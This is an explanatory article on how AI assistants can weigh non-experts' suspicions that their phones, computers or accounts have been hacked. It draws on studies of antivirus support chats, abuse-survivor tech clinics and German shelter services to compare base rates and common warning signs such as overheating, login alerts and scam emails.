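# How AI assistants should assess non-experts' reports that their devices have been hacked

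## What is an AI assistant being asked when someone says they have been hacked?

People without security training often suspect that someone has broken into their phone, computer or online accounts. Many now ask an AI assistant about it, either a chatbot built on a large language model or an agent that can also use software tools. The assistant has to judge what has probably happened and what the person can safely do about it, usually from the person's description alone.

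People often ask for help because they think they have been hacked. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (Thomas, Matthews et al., 2026) identified about four million posts from 2021 to 2025 seeking help with digital privacy, safety or security. Of these, 15.7% concerned a compromise, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include suspected ones. Posting fell in late 2025, and the researchers speculate that people had started asking language models instead. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu et al., 2026) found 14,727 security and privacy prompts in a collection of 1.6 million English-language chatbot conversations. That collection probably overrepresents people interested in technology, so it may underrepresent frightened novices.

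### One message and its possible explanations

A typical message might read: "My phone keeps getting hot and my ex knew where I was on Saturday. Am I hacked?"

The user's suspicion is reasonable. In *What Is Stalkerware?*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells consumers to look for an overheating phone and for an abuser who knows their exact location, and this user has noticed both. But the message fits at least seven explanations.

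| Explanation | Could it explain the heat? | Could it explain what the ex knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on the phone | Yes, if it is constantly active | Yes |
| Someone else's access to an online account | Not usually | Yes, if the account shows the phone's location |
| A sharing setting that is still on | Not usually | Yes |
| A physical tracker in a car or bag | No | Yes |
| A scam message claiming that the phone is infected or watched | No | No, though it can start the worry |
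| A fault, such as an ageing battery | Yes | No |
| Normal behaviour | Yes: navigation, video, charging, an update | Yes: a mutual friend, a public post, a guess |

The message doesn't link the heat to the ex, so the two complaints could have separate causes. An old battery and a forgotten location-sharing setting would together produce the same report as monitoring software. Monitoring software is an appealing explanation largely because it is the only technical cause in the table that explains both complaints by itself.

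It is easy to forget that the information may have come from other people. The National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US advocacy group, reminds survivors in its *Spyware / Stalkerware Overview* that someone may learn about their activity by handling the device, entering their accounts or asking around. The range of possible sources widens further when the complaint goes beyond location. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions from a Reddit forum on stalking into 11 named categories of misused technology, and unauthorised access and device compromise make up only one of them. Others include spoofed phone numbers, payment platforms and the people-search websites that sell home addresses, so an ex who turns up at a user's new flat may have found it without access to anything the user owns.

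### Device compromise and account compromise

Device compromise means that someone else can read or control a phone or computer without the owner's permission, usually through software on the device. Account compromise means that someone else can sign in to an online account. They can do that from their own laptop in another city, even if the user's phone is not compromised. Either can lead to exfiltration, the copying of data to someone not entitled to it.

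The difference matters because the remedies differ. Resetting a phone will remove most monitoring software, but it won't keep out an ex who knows the email password. Changing the password will, unless software on the phone captures the new one. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) quotes an abuse survivor working this out without help, wondering whether a new password would solve the problem or whether the abuser would get that one too "through whatever spy thing he has".

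One compromised account can also expose the passwords to others. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed et al., 2019) describes three people who kept their passwords in files that synced to a compromised iCloud account. Several others had emailed new passwords to themselves through accounts the abuser could probably read.

Four kinds of software come up repeatedly in these cases:

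- Stalkerware is commercial software that someone installs secretly on a phone to monitor its user, often a partner. The FTC warns that some of it hides in the phone's settings under a dull name such as "System Service".
- A dual-use app is a legitimate app, such as a phone finder or a child monitor, that someone can turn to surveillance. Whether it is a threat depends on who set it up and who receives the data.
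- Mercenary spyware, such as Pegasus, is costly spyware that companies sell to governments for use against selected targets. Apple puts the cost of such attacks in the millions of dollars and describes the targets as a very small number of specific people. They are often journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats, according to the Apple notice quoted in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware*.
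- An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and login sessions, typically for criminals who have no personal interest in the victim. In December 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) reported that infostealers had hit thousands of Australians in recent months.

Infostealers can turn a device infection into an account compromise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists browser cookies among the things they take, and some cookies keep a person signed in to a website. A thief who copies one may be able to enter the account without the password, even after the owner has cleaned the computer. What looks like an account problem can also originate on the device. Thomas and colleagues quote a gamer who had changed a password, signed out every session and turned on two-factor authentication, yet still found an intruder in the account. The researchers suggest that the gamer's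 own machine may have been infected, in which case more advice about securing the account would not have helped.

### What the word "hacked" reports

Few people who write "I've been hacked" have one of these definitions in mind. The best evidence on what they do mean comes from a tech clinic in New York, where trained technologists examine the devices and accounts of abuse survivors. Freed and colleagues analysed consultations with 31 of its clients. Seven said that their abuser had "hacked" accounts or devices. Fifteen described suspicious device behaviour, such as static, crackles or echoes on calls, and 18 raised a general fear of surveillance. The researchers found it extremely hard to turn these descriptions into something they could investigate.

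Clients who said they had been hacked were often right that there was a problem but vague or wrong about how it happened. One client said that her ex could see whatever she did, including her web browsing. The team checked her laptop and found a browser extension she did not recognise that could track her browsing. Havron and colleagues, reporting on 44 clients from the same field study, found that weak passwords, family sharing or a sign-in from the abuser's own device often best explained complaints of illicit account access. The team found no problem for 19 clients, and for two more it could neither find a cause nor settle their worry.

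An assistant does best to treat "hacked" as a report that needs interpreting, because it usually combines something the person noticed, a theory about the cause and a request. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reproduces a question from a woman who writes that her ex-husband used "some sort of program" to track her, got into her bank accounts and changed the passwords. She asks how to wipe the program from her phone, tablet, desktop and laptop. The bank access and the changed passwords are observations. The program is partly a theory, and account compromise would explain the same events at least as well. If that is what happened, she could wipe all four devices and he could still sign in. She may also be right about the program, so it is worth asking whether she has seen it.

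Models can err by treating a user's suspicion as an established fact or by dismissing it as a mistake. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on 450 questions about digital safety, describes a response that called an account login "incredibly alarming" without considering that a family might share the account. It also describes models dismissing possible location tracking as mere intimidation in response to a question about stalking.

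The assistant also has to work out what the person wants. In a sample of 250 Reddit posts on all digital safety topics, Thomas and colleagues found that 66% of writers wanted to understand their situation, 40% wanted to know what to do, and 19% wanted reassurance or other emotional support. Many wanted more than one of these. Someone who asks "Am I hacked?" may only want an explanation, or may need to decide tonight whether to go home. A literal answer can fail to give them what they need. If the ex in the example is using location sharing that the user turned on two years ago, "no, you have not been hacked" is arguably correct, but the ex can still see everywhere the user goes.

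### What the assistant can observe

With text alone, the assistant can't observe the phone and has only the user's account. That account can still include facts that no scan would find, such as who bought the phone, who knows the passcode, and exactly what the ex knew and when. Havron and colleagues learned by asking that four of the clients they saw were still on a shared phone plan or had an abuser who paid for theirs. Text is also the setting that researchers have measured most directly. Meiklejohn and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both scored models on single written messages, without letting them ask the user questions.

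Screenshots add a good deal of information, particularly about accounts. They can show which devices are signed in, who receives the phone's location, which apps have used the battery, or the wording of a suspicious message. When Havron and colleagues checked such pages, they found "trusted" devices on four clients' iCloud accounts that the clients either did not recognise or knew to be the abuser's. Email and social media accounts showed unknown or abuser sign-ins for another eight clients. The user still has to identify whose device each one is. They may also need directions to the right page, since none of the participants in Freed and colleagues' study had known that they could see a list of devices with recent access. A screenshot also shows only the page the user chose to capture. Many stalkerware apps do not appear in the phone's visible menus, so an innocent-looking app list does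 little to rule them out.

An assistant with permission to inspect the device or account can read settings and sign-in records directly. Thomas and colleagues suggest that agents could interpret permission settings on the screen or even change them. How much an assistant can learn depends on what the permission covers. With access to an email account, it can see the sign-in history but not what software is on the phone. An assistant running as an ordinary phone app may learn little about other apps, because phone operating systems restrict what apps can see of each other.

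Havron and colleagues' scanner avoids that restriction by reading the list of installed apps from a laptop over a USB cable, including apps hidden from an Android phone's menu. Across 75 devices it flagged 79 apps. Of these, 18 were irrelevant and 61 were dual-use apps, all but one of which the clients recognised. An assistant that reported the raw list would have alarmed many people about apps they already knew, such as phone finders. Mercenary spyware is even harder to confirm. Apple warns people it believes such spyware has targeted, but Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?* points out that the warning indicates an attempt, and that only forensic analysis can confirm whether it succeeded.

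In all three settings, the intruder may also be able to see the conversation. The *Spyware / Stalkerware Overview* warns that anything a person does on a monitored device may reach whoever is monitoring it. The usual advice is therefore to seek help using a safe device, one that the suspected intruder has never handled and whose accounts they cannot access.

### Reasoning without certainty

The assistant can rarely confirm the cause, so it has to think in probabilities. The base rate is how common a condition is in a given group, before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a sign appears with a compromise as without one.

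In an example with invented figures, 10 of 1,000 phone owners have stalkerware on their phones, a base rate of 1%. If 60% of phones with stalkerware run hot and 30% of phones without it do, the likelihood ratio of a hot phone is 2. Six of the 10 affected phones and 297 of the 990 others run hot. Of the 303 people with hot phones, about 2% have stalkerware.

Now suppose that the 1,000 people have all recently left controlling partners, and that 100 of them have stalkerware. A hot phone is no stronger a sign of stalkerware than before, but 60 of the 330 hot phones now have it, or about 18%. An assistant should therefore answer the same report of a hot phone differently depending on the writer's circumstances.

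A false alarm is telling someone they are compromised when they are not, and false reassurance is telling someone they are safe when they are compromised. In the first group, an assistant that blamed stalkerware for every hot phone would raise 297 false alarms, while one that told all 303 owners they were safe would give false reassurance to at least six. The counts alone don't show which policy is worse, because the two errors are not equally harmful.

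In its guide *Stalkerware*, the National Network to End Domestic Violence tells survivors that the most common sign of monitoring is the other person's suspicious behaviour, such as knowing too much. If an ex repeatedly knows about trips that the user told nobody about, that is strong evidence that the ex has some source of information. It is much weaker evidence of which source, because stalkerware, a shared location setting and a tracker in the car would all reveal the trips. The likelihood ratio for this sign can therefore be high for monitoring in general but close to 1 for one method of monitoring over another.

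### The medical analogy

This reasoning resembles a doctor's, a comparison Havron and colleagues made when they named their approach "clinical computer security". They argued that victims of dangerous digital attacks should have a trained person to see, just as people take illnesses to doctors and legal trouble to lawyers. They also adapted medicine's "chief complaint", the problem that brings the patient in, into the client's "chief concern". The comparison suits an AI assistant in one important respect, because a doctor can take a patient's pain seriously without accepting the patient's diagnosis.

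The comparison with medicine holds less well for symptoms and tests. Medicine has vague symptoms too, but for many of them a doctor can order a test of known accuracy. A hot or glitchy phone rarely points to a specific cause, and often no such test exists. Havron and colleagues reported that professionals who worked with survivors of abuse, lacking anything better, tended to assume spyware whenever a phone acted strangely. When the researchers examined devices themselves, they mostly found a plausible way for the abuser to gain access, but no proof that the abuser had used it.

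The analogy fails completely when the cause is a person who can react. Tabassum and colleagues warn that changing a password, resetting a device or blocking someone can destroy evidence or alert an abuser, whose behaviour may get worse if they notice that they have lost access or that the victim is seeking help. A paralegal who advised Havron and colleagues could think of cases where it would be better to leave spyware in place and others where it should be removed immediately.

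## How often is a suspicion of hacking correct?

Researchers have measured the accuracy of hacking suspicions only in particular groups, such as antivirus customers who contacted support and abuse survivors who visited a tech clinic. These groups differ too much for an assistant to average their rates into one base rate for everyone who suspects hacking.

The rate also depends on what counts as correct. Someone who writes "I've been hacked" may be right that something is wrong, that an attacker caused it, or that someone can read the phone now. In the antivirus study, about 80% of the customers who suspected an attack had some problem worth dealing with, but experts agreed that it was an attack in 44% of cases. In the clinic study, about half of the survivors had a weakness that an abuser could use, while 7% had possible spyware.

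### Antivirus customers

The study closest to an assistant's situation is *A Field Study of Computer-Security Perceptions Using Anti-Virus Customer-Support Chats* (Sharif, Roundy and colleagues, 2019), which examined what Norton antivirus customers typed when they opened a support chat. Customers had up to 255 characters to answer the prompt "please describe your issue". Symantec, which made Norton at the time, supplied 189,272 security-related messages from July 2015 to June 2018.

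Three researchers with 8 to 16 years of experience in computer security analysed 650 of the messages. They developed categories from 150 and applied them to the other 500, of which 492 were usable. For each message they recorded what the customer had noticed, what the customer thought was wrong, and what they thought was the most likely explanation. They did not examine the computers, so some of their diagnoses could be wrong. When they checked ten diagnoses against full chat transcripts, four transcripts supported the diagnosis and six were inconclusive. But the researchers had about as much information as a chatbot reading a user's first message.

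Customers and experts agreed on most kinds of problem. When customers thought the problem was a scam, for instance, the experts diagnosed one about 92% of the time. They agreed less often about attacks, which customers suspected in about 46% of all cases, nearly always blaming malware, and experts diagnosed in about 22%. When customers suspected an attack, the experts' diagnoses were as follows.

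| Experts' diagnosis | Share of customers who suspected an attack |
|---|---|
| An attack | 44% |
| A scam, such as a fake virus warning | 26% |
| No active security problem | 18% |
| An unwanted program, such as a toolbar that shows adverts | 10% |

These percentages imply that customers had suspected an attack in roughly nine out of ten of the cases that the experts called attacks, and in about a third of the other cases. A suspicion was therefore some evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 3. That ratio may overstate how accurate the customers' suspicions were, because the experts relied only on what the customers told them. It also leaves out people who had an infection and never noticed it.

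About 23% of the messages mentioned no symptom. The two most common symptoms were warnings from Norton and warnings from other sources, each in about 20% of messages. Customers also reported pop-up adverts, lost internet connections, slow or crashing computers, antivirus software that would not run, online accounts that sent strange messages and, in one case, the character "2" typing itself endlessly.

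About 66% of the customers who reported a warning from outside Norton suspected an attack, but the experts judged that about 73% of these warnings came from scams. In a sample of 100 scam cases, 48 customers had contacted support believing the scam was genuine, and five had paid the scammers. In about 69% of the cases involving slow or crashing computers, the experts saw no security problem and thought a failing disk or too many running programs could explain the trouble.

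Customers also mistook compromised accounts for compromised devices. When something went wrong with an email or social media account, nearly all of them suspected an attack on their computer. The researchers thought it more likely that someone had obtained the password from a data breach.

Experts agreed with about 39% of the customers who were certain of their diagnosis and about 52% of those who expressed doubt. The difference was only borderline significant, so it doesn't show that confident people are worse at diagnosis. But these figures give an assistant no reason to believe someone more because they sound sure.

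The 44% figure is probably too high for most people who ask a chatbot about a strange device. One of the researchers looked more closely at 100 of the messages the team had coded as attacks. In 53, antivirus software had already detected something. The software had trouble removing the infection in 29 of these cases. In the other 24, the customer wanted to know how to clean up, although the software had already taken preventive action in 21 of them. Another 15 messages contained direct evidence, such as ransomware or the name of a specific piece of malware, and 14 described symptoms that the experts attributed to an attack, usually without much certainty.

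The remaining 18 offered little beyond a statement such as "I have a virus", which the experts accepted. If all the reports of that kind were wrong, the agreement rate would fall from 44% to about 35%. Someone whose only evidence is a hot phone has no antivirus detection, so the starting probability that they are right should be lower still. The study also provides little evidence about phones, since 87% of the customers wrote in from Windows computers and only 7% from Android or Apple mobile devices.

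### Abuse survivors at a clinic

Havron and colleagues could inspect the devices, so their New York study is a better guide to what was actually on them. The 44 survivors brought 105 devices. Twenty survivors said that their abuser had hacked their accounts or knew their secrets, and 18 had a general fear of tracking or spyware but no specific reason to suspect it. Ten were worried about their location, and ten had glitchy phones. Some survivors had more than one of these concerns.

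The team found at least one vulnerability for 23 clients, or 52%. The rest were the 19 with no detected problem and the two unexplained cases. Some of the 23 clients had several problems:

- 14 had a possible password compromise, usually because the abuser knew or could guess the password.
- 12 had unknown devices, or devices belonging to the abuser, connected to their accounts.
- Four had a family or phone plan that the abuser shared or paid for.
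- Three had potential spyware.
- One had a "rooted" Android tablet, meaning that someone had removed the system's normal restrictions. The abuser had bought it for her.

The 52% measures exposure, and the rate of actual intrusion may be lower because the team mostly lacked proof that an abuser had used the weakness it found. The unexplained devices on the accounts of 12 clients (27% of the total) are better evidence of account compromise, though a device that a client doesn't recognise might be her own old phone.

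The spyware finds were the browser extension that could track a client's browsing, a second extension on another client's laptop, and an unfamiliar phone app for controlling home surveillance cameras. No client turned out to have typical stalkerware, the hidden phone-monitoring products that people usually have in mind when they fear spyware.

Spyware is probably more common among survivors who still live with a controlling partner. All but one of the clients had stopped living with the abuser. Almost all had changed or reset their devices since leaving, which removes most spyware, and many abusers no longer had the physical access they would need to reinstall it. The scan could also have missed something. The 19 clients with no detected problem may have been hacked in the past, because a reset would have removed both the spyware and the evidence of it.

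In the other direction, the clinic recruited people who were specifically worried about technology, so its rates are probably higher than those for abuse survivors in general. The sample is also small. Three cases out of 44 is about 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, before any allowance for bias. Havron and colleagues warn against using the study to estimate how likely spyware is.

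They do suggest one explanation for the low number that would apply well beyond New York. Many of the abusers could apparently watch their victims through compromised accounts and so may not have needed spyware.

### German shelters and counselling services

German evidence points the same way, although it comes from professionals' judgements rather than inspections. Frauenhauskoordinierung's *Digitale (Ex-)Partnerschaftsgewalt* (2026) describes a pilot project in which two IT advisers helped women's shelter staff with suspected tracking and surveillance. They held 64 consultations between October 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 42% involved clear signs of surveillance, and another 38% involved only a suspicion or a wish to take precautions. Most of the rest were general questions. Clear signs were therefore present in just over half of the consultations about an actual case.

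The advisers worked almost entirely by phone and email, so, like a chatbot, they usually had to rely on what someone told them. Some shelter staff said that they could check unremarkable devices themselves and mainly called the advisers when they noticed something odd, which would raise the 42%.

Questions about Google accounts and Apple IDs were especially common, and stalkerware came up in about a quarter of the consultations. But Frauenhauskoordinierung says abusers quite rarely use stalkerware, or other complex or expensive technology, while the victim is staying in a shelter. In this setting at least, people seem to ask about stalkerware more often than they encounter it.

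A larger survey appeared on 25 November 2026. Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt, a German initiative that advises shelters on digital abuse, surveyed 175 professionals at shelters and counselling services. *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that 51% of their consultations involved abuse through technology. The professionals estimated the figures from their consultations over the previous four weeks, and victims did not answer the survey.

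*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), a summary of the survey by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, gives how many times professionals mentioned each method.

| Method | Mentions per 100 technology-related consultations |
|---|---|
| Entering the victim's accounts or using her devices, all forms together | 91.2 |
| Linking her messaging app to the abuser's computer, one of those forms | 24.3 |
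| Bluetooth trackers | 6.3 |
| Stalkerware | 2.8 |

The 91.2 figure counts mentions, and one consultation can produce several. For example, 30 women who each described three kinds of access would add 90 mentions to the total. The figure is therefore not necessarily the percentage of consultations that involved unauthorised access, although Schwarzbeck reports that such access was involved in 90% of cases. If each method counts only once per consultation, the share involving any account or device access could be anywhere between 24%, the figure for messaging apps alone, and 91%.

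The ambiguity matters less for stalkerware, because it is a single method. On the same assumption, it came up in about 2.8% of the technology-related consultations, or roughly 1.4% of all consultations, since about half were technology-related. The true rate could well be higher. According to the survey report, its figures probably understate digital abuse, partly because professionals may fail to recognise it and victims may be too ashamed to raise it. Hidden software is probably easier to overlook than an ex who keeps quoting private messages. On the other hand, professionals interested in the subject may have been more willing to take part, which could raise the figures.

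Schwarzbeck contrasts the 51% with a police figure of about 13%, the share of partner violence cases in which the internet is used in committing the offence. The police figure covers only cases that have come to police attention, whereas the survey covers women who have sought help from a specialist service. The survey also defines technology more broadly, while "the internet" in the police figure may not include an abuser who picks up his wife's unlocked phone. Neither figure gives the rate for everyone who experiences partner violence.

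### Malware on ordinary home computers

People who seek help are a selected group, so it is useful to know how often malware turns up among people who haven't asked for help. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*. They recruited 50 home users, mainly by advertising on a university campus in Montreal, and sold each an identical Windows 7 laptop with antivirus software. From November 2011 to February 2012, the participants used the laptops normally and brought them in for monthly inspections.

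The antivirus program detected threats on 19 of the 50 machines (38%). This figure measures exposure, because the program was there to block the threats. Monthly inspections for anything it had missed found 20 items on 10 machines (20%). Twelve were merely unwanted software, seven were adware and one was a fake antivirus program. If only the adware and the fake antivirus program count as malware, the rate falls to 12%.

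The rate would be even lower, at one machine out of 50 (2%), under a strict definition of device compromise. Only the fake antivirus program had clearly taken control of a laptop. It closed every program the user opened, apart from web browsers, and asked for payment details. The researchers could not tell whether the adware did anything worse than show adverts and redirect searches, such as stealing personal information.

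The fake antivirus was also the only one of the 20 items that a user reported. The others included toolbars and browser add-ons that could change the home page or redirect searches, and their users had installed them without realising it. So an assistant can't assume that people who have noticed nothing wrong have no unwanted software on their computers.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues compare their results with two older figures. In 2009, the security company SurfRight reported that its scanner, used by 107,435 people over 55 days, had found infections on 32% of the machines that already had protection and 46% of those without it. The researchers point out that people may run such a scanner because they already suspect an infection, which would explain why these rates are higher than the researchers' own. In 2010, 31% of users told Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, that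 they had had a virus on a home computer in the previous 12 months. These infections were self-reported, and many Norton customers who reported infections had misdiagnosed a scam or an ordinary fault.

These figures are all more than a decade old and concern computers, so an assistant shouldn't apply them to a present-day phone. They do show how much the measured infection rate can depend on the definition of infection and the choice of sample.

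### Why antivirus counts are not population rates

News stories about stalkerware often quote Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company that counts the users whose phones its software finds such apps on. It counted 31,031 users in 2023 and more than 34,000 in 2024–2025. The periods differ, so these figures are not evidence of growth.

To turn either number into a rate, we would need to know how many phones Kaspersky was checking. If it was checking 30 million, 31,031 would be about one phone in 1,000. If it was checking 300 million, it would be about one in 10,000. Even then, the rate would apply only to Kaspersky's customers, who may be more cautious than other people or may have installed the software because they were already suspicious. The number of customers also varies by country, so a country can rise in the rankings just because Kaspersky has gained customers there.

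The counts miss cases for other reasons too. An abuser who has the phone and its passcode may be able to disable the antivirus program before installing anything. The program only detects apps it recognises, may not flag dual-use apps, and can't detect account compromise. However, a detection doesn't show who installed the app or whether the phone's owner knew about it. The totals establish that tens of thousands of people had such apps on their phones, which is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, but they don't show how likely any one user is to have one.

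### Rates by group

The table below brings together the rates for which the group and the definition are reasonably clear.

| Group | Source and period | What counted as a compromise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton customers who suspected an attack | Sharif and colleagues, 2015–2018 | Experts thought an attack most likely, from the message alone | 44% |
| All Norton customers with a usable security message (492) | Sharif and colleagues, 2015–2018 | The same | 22% |
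| Abuse survivors at a New York clinic (44) | Havron and colleagues, published 2019 | Any weakness an abuser could plausibly use | 52% |
| The same survivors | Havron and colleagues, published 2019 | An unknown device, or the abuser's, on an account | 27% |
| The same survivors | Havron and colleagues, published 2019 | Potential spyware | 7% |
| IT consultations for German shelters (64) | Frauenhauskoordinierung, 2023–2025 | Clear signs of surveillance, as judged in the consultation | 42% |
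| Technology-related consultations at German services (estimates by 175 professionals) | *Digital abuse by partners and family members*, 2026 | A mention of stalkerware | 2.8 mentions per 100 |
| Home users in Montreal (50) | Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, 2011–2012 | Adware or fake antivirus that the real antivirus missed, over four months | 12% |
| People who chose to scan a protected computer | SurfRight, cited by Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, 2009 | An infection found by the scanner | 32% |
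| Computer users in the European Union | Eurostat, cited by Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, 2010 | A virus that the user reported, over 12 months | 31% |

The rates run from under 3% to 52%, and much of the spread comes from the differing definitions in the third column. Even within the New York clinic, the figure falls from 52% to 7% when the definition narrows from "an abuser could get in" to "there may be spyware". An assistant that quotes any of these numbers should say what that number measures. Telling a survivor that she has "a 52% chance of being hacked" would badly misrepresent the study.

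The relative frequency of different problems is more consistent than the rates. In New York, four times as many clients had an unexplained device on an account as had potential spyware. In Germany, professionals mentioned linked messaging apps nearly nine times as often as stalkerware. Both ratios are probably somewhat exaggerated, because reading a sign-in list is easier than finding a hidden app. They also come largely from women who had left or were seeking help, and may be different for people who still live with the abuser. Still, research in two countries, using quite different methods, found access through accounts to be more common than spyware. When someone has left a controlling partner and fears that the ex is watching, an assistant should consider account compromise more likely than spyware.

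A Norton customer with an alarming pop-up needs a different starting point, because the most likely explanation is a scam. But an assistant often can't tell which group the user belongs to. Suppose, with invented shares, that one in ten people asking has recently left an abuser and has a 27% chance of account compromise, while everyone else has a 2% chance. The average is 4.5%, which is far too low for the first group and more than twice the true rate for the second. The first group would also account for 60% of the compromised accounts. So finding out whether the user has a particular person in mind helps more than refining the average.

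Such a history is also too common for an assistant to assume that a user doesn't have one. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey from 2016–2017 in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had been stalked by an intimate partner at some time. These figures cover all kinds of stalking over a lifetime, so they don't measure how many people are currently under surveillance, let alone how many have compromised phones. But they do mean that a chatbot with millions of users will regularly hear from people whose risk resembles that of the clinic's clients.

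None of these groups resembles the journalists and activists whom governments target with mercenary spyware. The low rates of stalkerware in Germany or New York are therefore irrelevant to someone who has received a genuine Apple threat notification.

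## Which signs point to a compromise, and which are ordinary behaviour?

Lists of warning signs, such as the FTC's, describe what a compromise can cause, but not how often the same signs appear without one.

Researchers do not seem to have made that comparison for any commonly reported sign, so these signs have no established likelihood ratios. An assistant can still judge a sign by what causes it, and above all by how many ordinary things can cause it.

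### Heat, slowness and short battery life

A phone gets hot when its processor, screen or radio works hard, such as when someone sets up a new phone, restores a backup, navigates in a car or plays a game with heavy graphics. It also gets hot after a software update, while apps reindex their data and the photo library tags faces and places again. Updates are especially misleading because many phones install them overnight, and the owner may only notice the heat the next day.

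*How to Fix Overheating iPhone, iPad, or iPod Touch*, a guide by the Support.com Tech Pro Team, lists further symptoms caused by heat: slower charging, a dim or black display, a weaker mobile signal and slower performance. Someone who left their phone on a sunny dashboard could accurately report that it is hot, slow, dim and prone to dropping calls.

Batteries also lose capacity with age. SlashGear's *Here's What You Need To Do If Your iPhone Starts Overheating* describes this decline as natural and gradual, and advises owners to worry when it happens suddenly in a hot phone. Even then, the concern is a damaged battery rather than a hack. A computer can also be slow for many reasons, and the experts who read Norton customers' messages usually attribute slowness to ordinary faults.

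### Calls, texts, processes and adverts

Poor coverage and busy networks cause most dropped calls. Static worries people more, perhaps because a badly installed wiretap on an old landline could cause noise. Software that records a mobile call copies the sound inside the phone, so it can record without adding noise. Static is more likely to come from a weak signal, a worn headset or a fault in the other person's phone.

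Odd texts are mostly spam, scams or wrong numbers. They may appear on lists of warning signs because some monitoring software has taken its commands by text message, but a stray text is very weak evidence of such software. If friends receive messages that the user did not send, and copies are in the user's sent folder, another person or a program probably used the account. If there are no copies, a scammer may have forged the sender's name or number, though an intruder could also have deleted them.

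People who look for spyware often find system processes they don't recognise. A healthy Windows computer runs dozens of them, including many copies of one called svchost.exe, and phones have background components with equally obscure names. Stalkerware can also have an unremarkable name, so the name alone is weak evidence of whether a device is compromised.

An advert that seems to follow a conversation does not show that a hacker or an ex can read the phone. Advertisers can use searches, purchases and location, and they can group people who share a home internet connection. If two friends discuss camping and one of them looks up tents at the other's house, both may see adverts for tents. People also tend to notice the adverts that match their conversations and forget the rest. Even if an app had used the microphone to choose an advert, that would be a company misusing a permission.

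### Why people infer hackers from faults

People interpret a fault using the ideas they already have about hackers and viruses. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, interviewed home computer users in the United States and identified eight "folk models", four about viruses and four about hackers. Folk models are informal explanations that people share and use to make decisions, whether or not they are accurate. Some interviewees thought of viruses as mischief written to annoy people, and others as badly written software that made computers malfunction. Some pictured hackers as young show-offs, and others as burglars looking for financial information.

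Most criminals who infect computers gain from staying unnoticed. Anyone who starts from the mistaken idea that viruses are mischief or buggy software will reasonably see a crashing computer as a symptom of one. Wash argued that botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals use to attack other people, take advantage of gaps in these ways of thinking about viruses. The owner of a computer in a botnet may see no trouble at all.

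The same models can make people too relaxed. Some interviewees believed that hackers only pursue rich or important targets ("big fish"), so they had reason to think they were safe. None of the four hacker models centres on a partner who already knows the passcode. A woman might therefore worry about static on her calls, which fits her idea of a hacker, and overlook the old tablet at her ex's house that still receives her messages.

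If an assistant only tells someone "that isn't hacking", the person keeps the same folk model of hacking, and the next fault may well frighten them again. Explaining how an update heats a phone at least gives them another way to interpret the heat.

### Login alerts, codes and sudden sign-outs

A login alert is better evidence than a hot phone because it usually records a real event, but the user often caused that event. Read AI, which makes a meeting assistant, says in *What to do if I notice an unexpected login to my account* that it sends a "new sign-in" email when it sees an unfamiliar device or browser. Private browsing can also trigger the email, because the browser discards the cookie that a service would use to recognise it.

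The password manager 1Password treats the browser and the Windows app on one computer as separate "devices", a staff member explained in *Login alert after opening an authenticated 1Password app on the PC*. In March 2024, another employee wrote in *Received unexpected email referencing a new sign in* that most new sign-in emails are expected. The company was also investigating a problem with its Safari extension that could trigger unexpected ones.

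Reported locations can also be misleading, because services estimate them from the internet address. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another computer, can make a user in Leeds appear to be in Amsterdam. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* describes the company's alerts as "often cautionary". Unexpected locations, sudden jumps in use and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions can all trigger them.

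In *New sign-in alert* (2025), a 1Password customer describes checking the list of linked devices after an alert. The names, internet addresses and locations were all correct, but the list showed iOS 17.4 for an iPhone running iOS 26.1, and the wrong version of macOS. The customer unlinked every recent device and generated a new password and secret key. The list may have kept old version numbers, in which case nothing was wrong. The matching details were probably better evidence of whose devices they were than the version numbers, although an alarmed user can't be expected to know that.

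An unexpected one-time code means someone may have tried to sign in. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my login* lists attempts from unfamiliar places or devices among the reasons for extra checks. Depending on the service, whoever triggered the code may know the password or may only have entered an email address or phone number, perhaps by mistake. The code alone does not show that they got in. It becomes dangerous if the user reads it out to a caller.

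A sudden sign-out can come from the provider rather than an attacker. James (2026), in *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, reported that infostealer malware had apparently taken active login sessions from users' computers, and that Anthropic ended sessions in response. This protected accounts, but a user whose session had been stolen could still have an infected computer. Usage figures were a more specific sign of compromise, because the thieves were using up account holders' allowances, as Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*.

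### Messages that claim a compromise

Some people suspect a compromise because a stranger has told them about one. If a scammer sends the same claim to a million people without knowing anything about their devices, the claim is as likely to reach someone with a clean computer as someone with an infected one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.

The best-known example is the extortion email. Tom's Guide's *New Sex Blackmail Scam Uses Your Password Against You* describes an early version that opened by quoting the recipient's password. The sender then claimed to have infected a pornography site, recorded the recipient's screen and webcam, and copied their contacts. Only the username, password, amount and Bitcoin address differed between copies. According to Caltech's *Sextortion scam*, such emails routinely go to people without a webcam.

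A real password in a scam email shows only that the sender has a copy of a stolen password list. Criminals steal email addresses and passwords from a website, the list circulates, and a scammer pastes each password into a standard message. The email is convincing because the password is real and private, so the recipient concludes that the sender got it from their computer. In most of the cases that Tom's Guide describes, the password was several years old.

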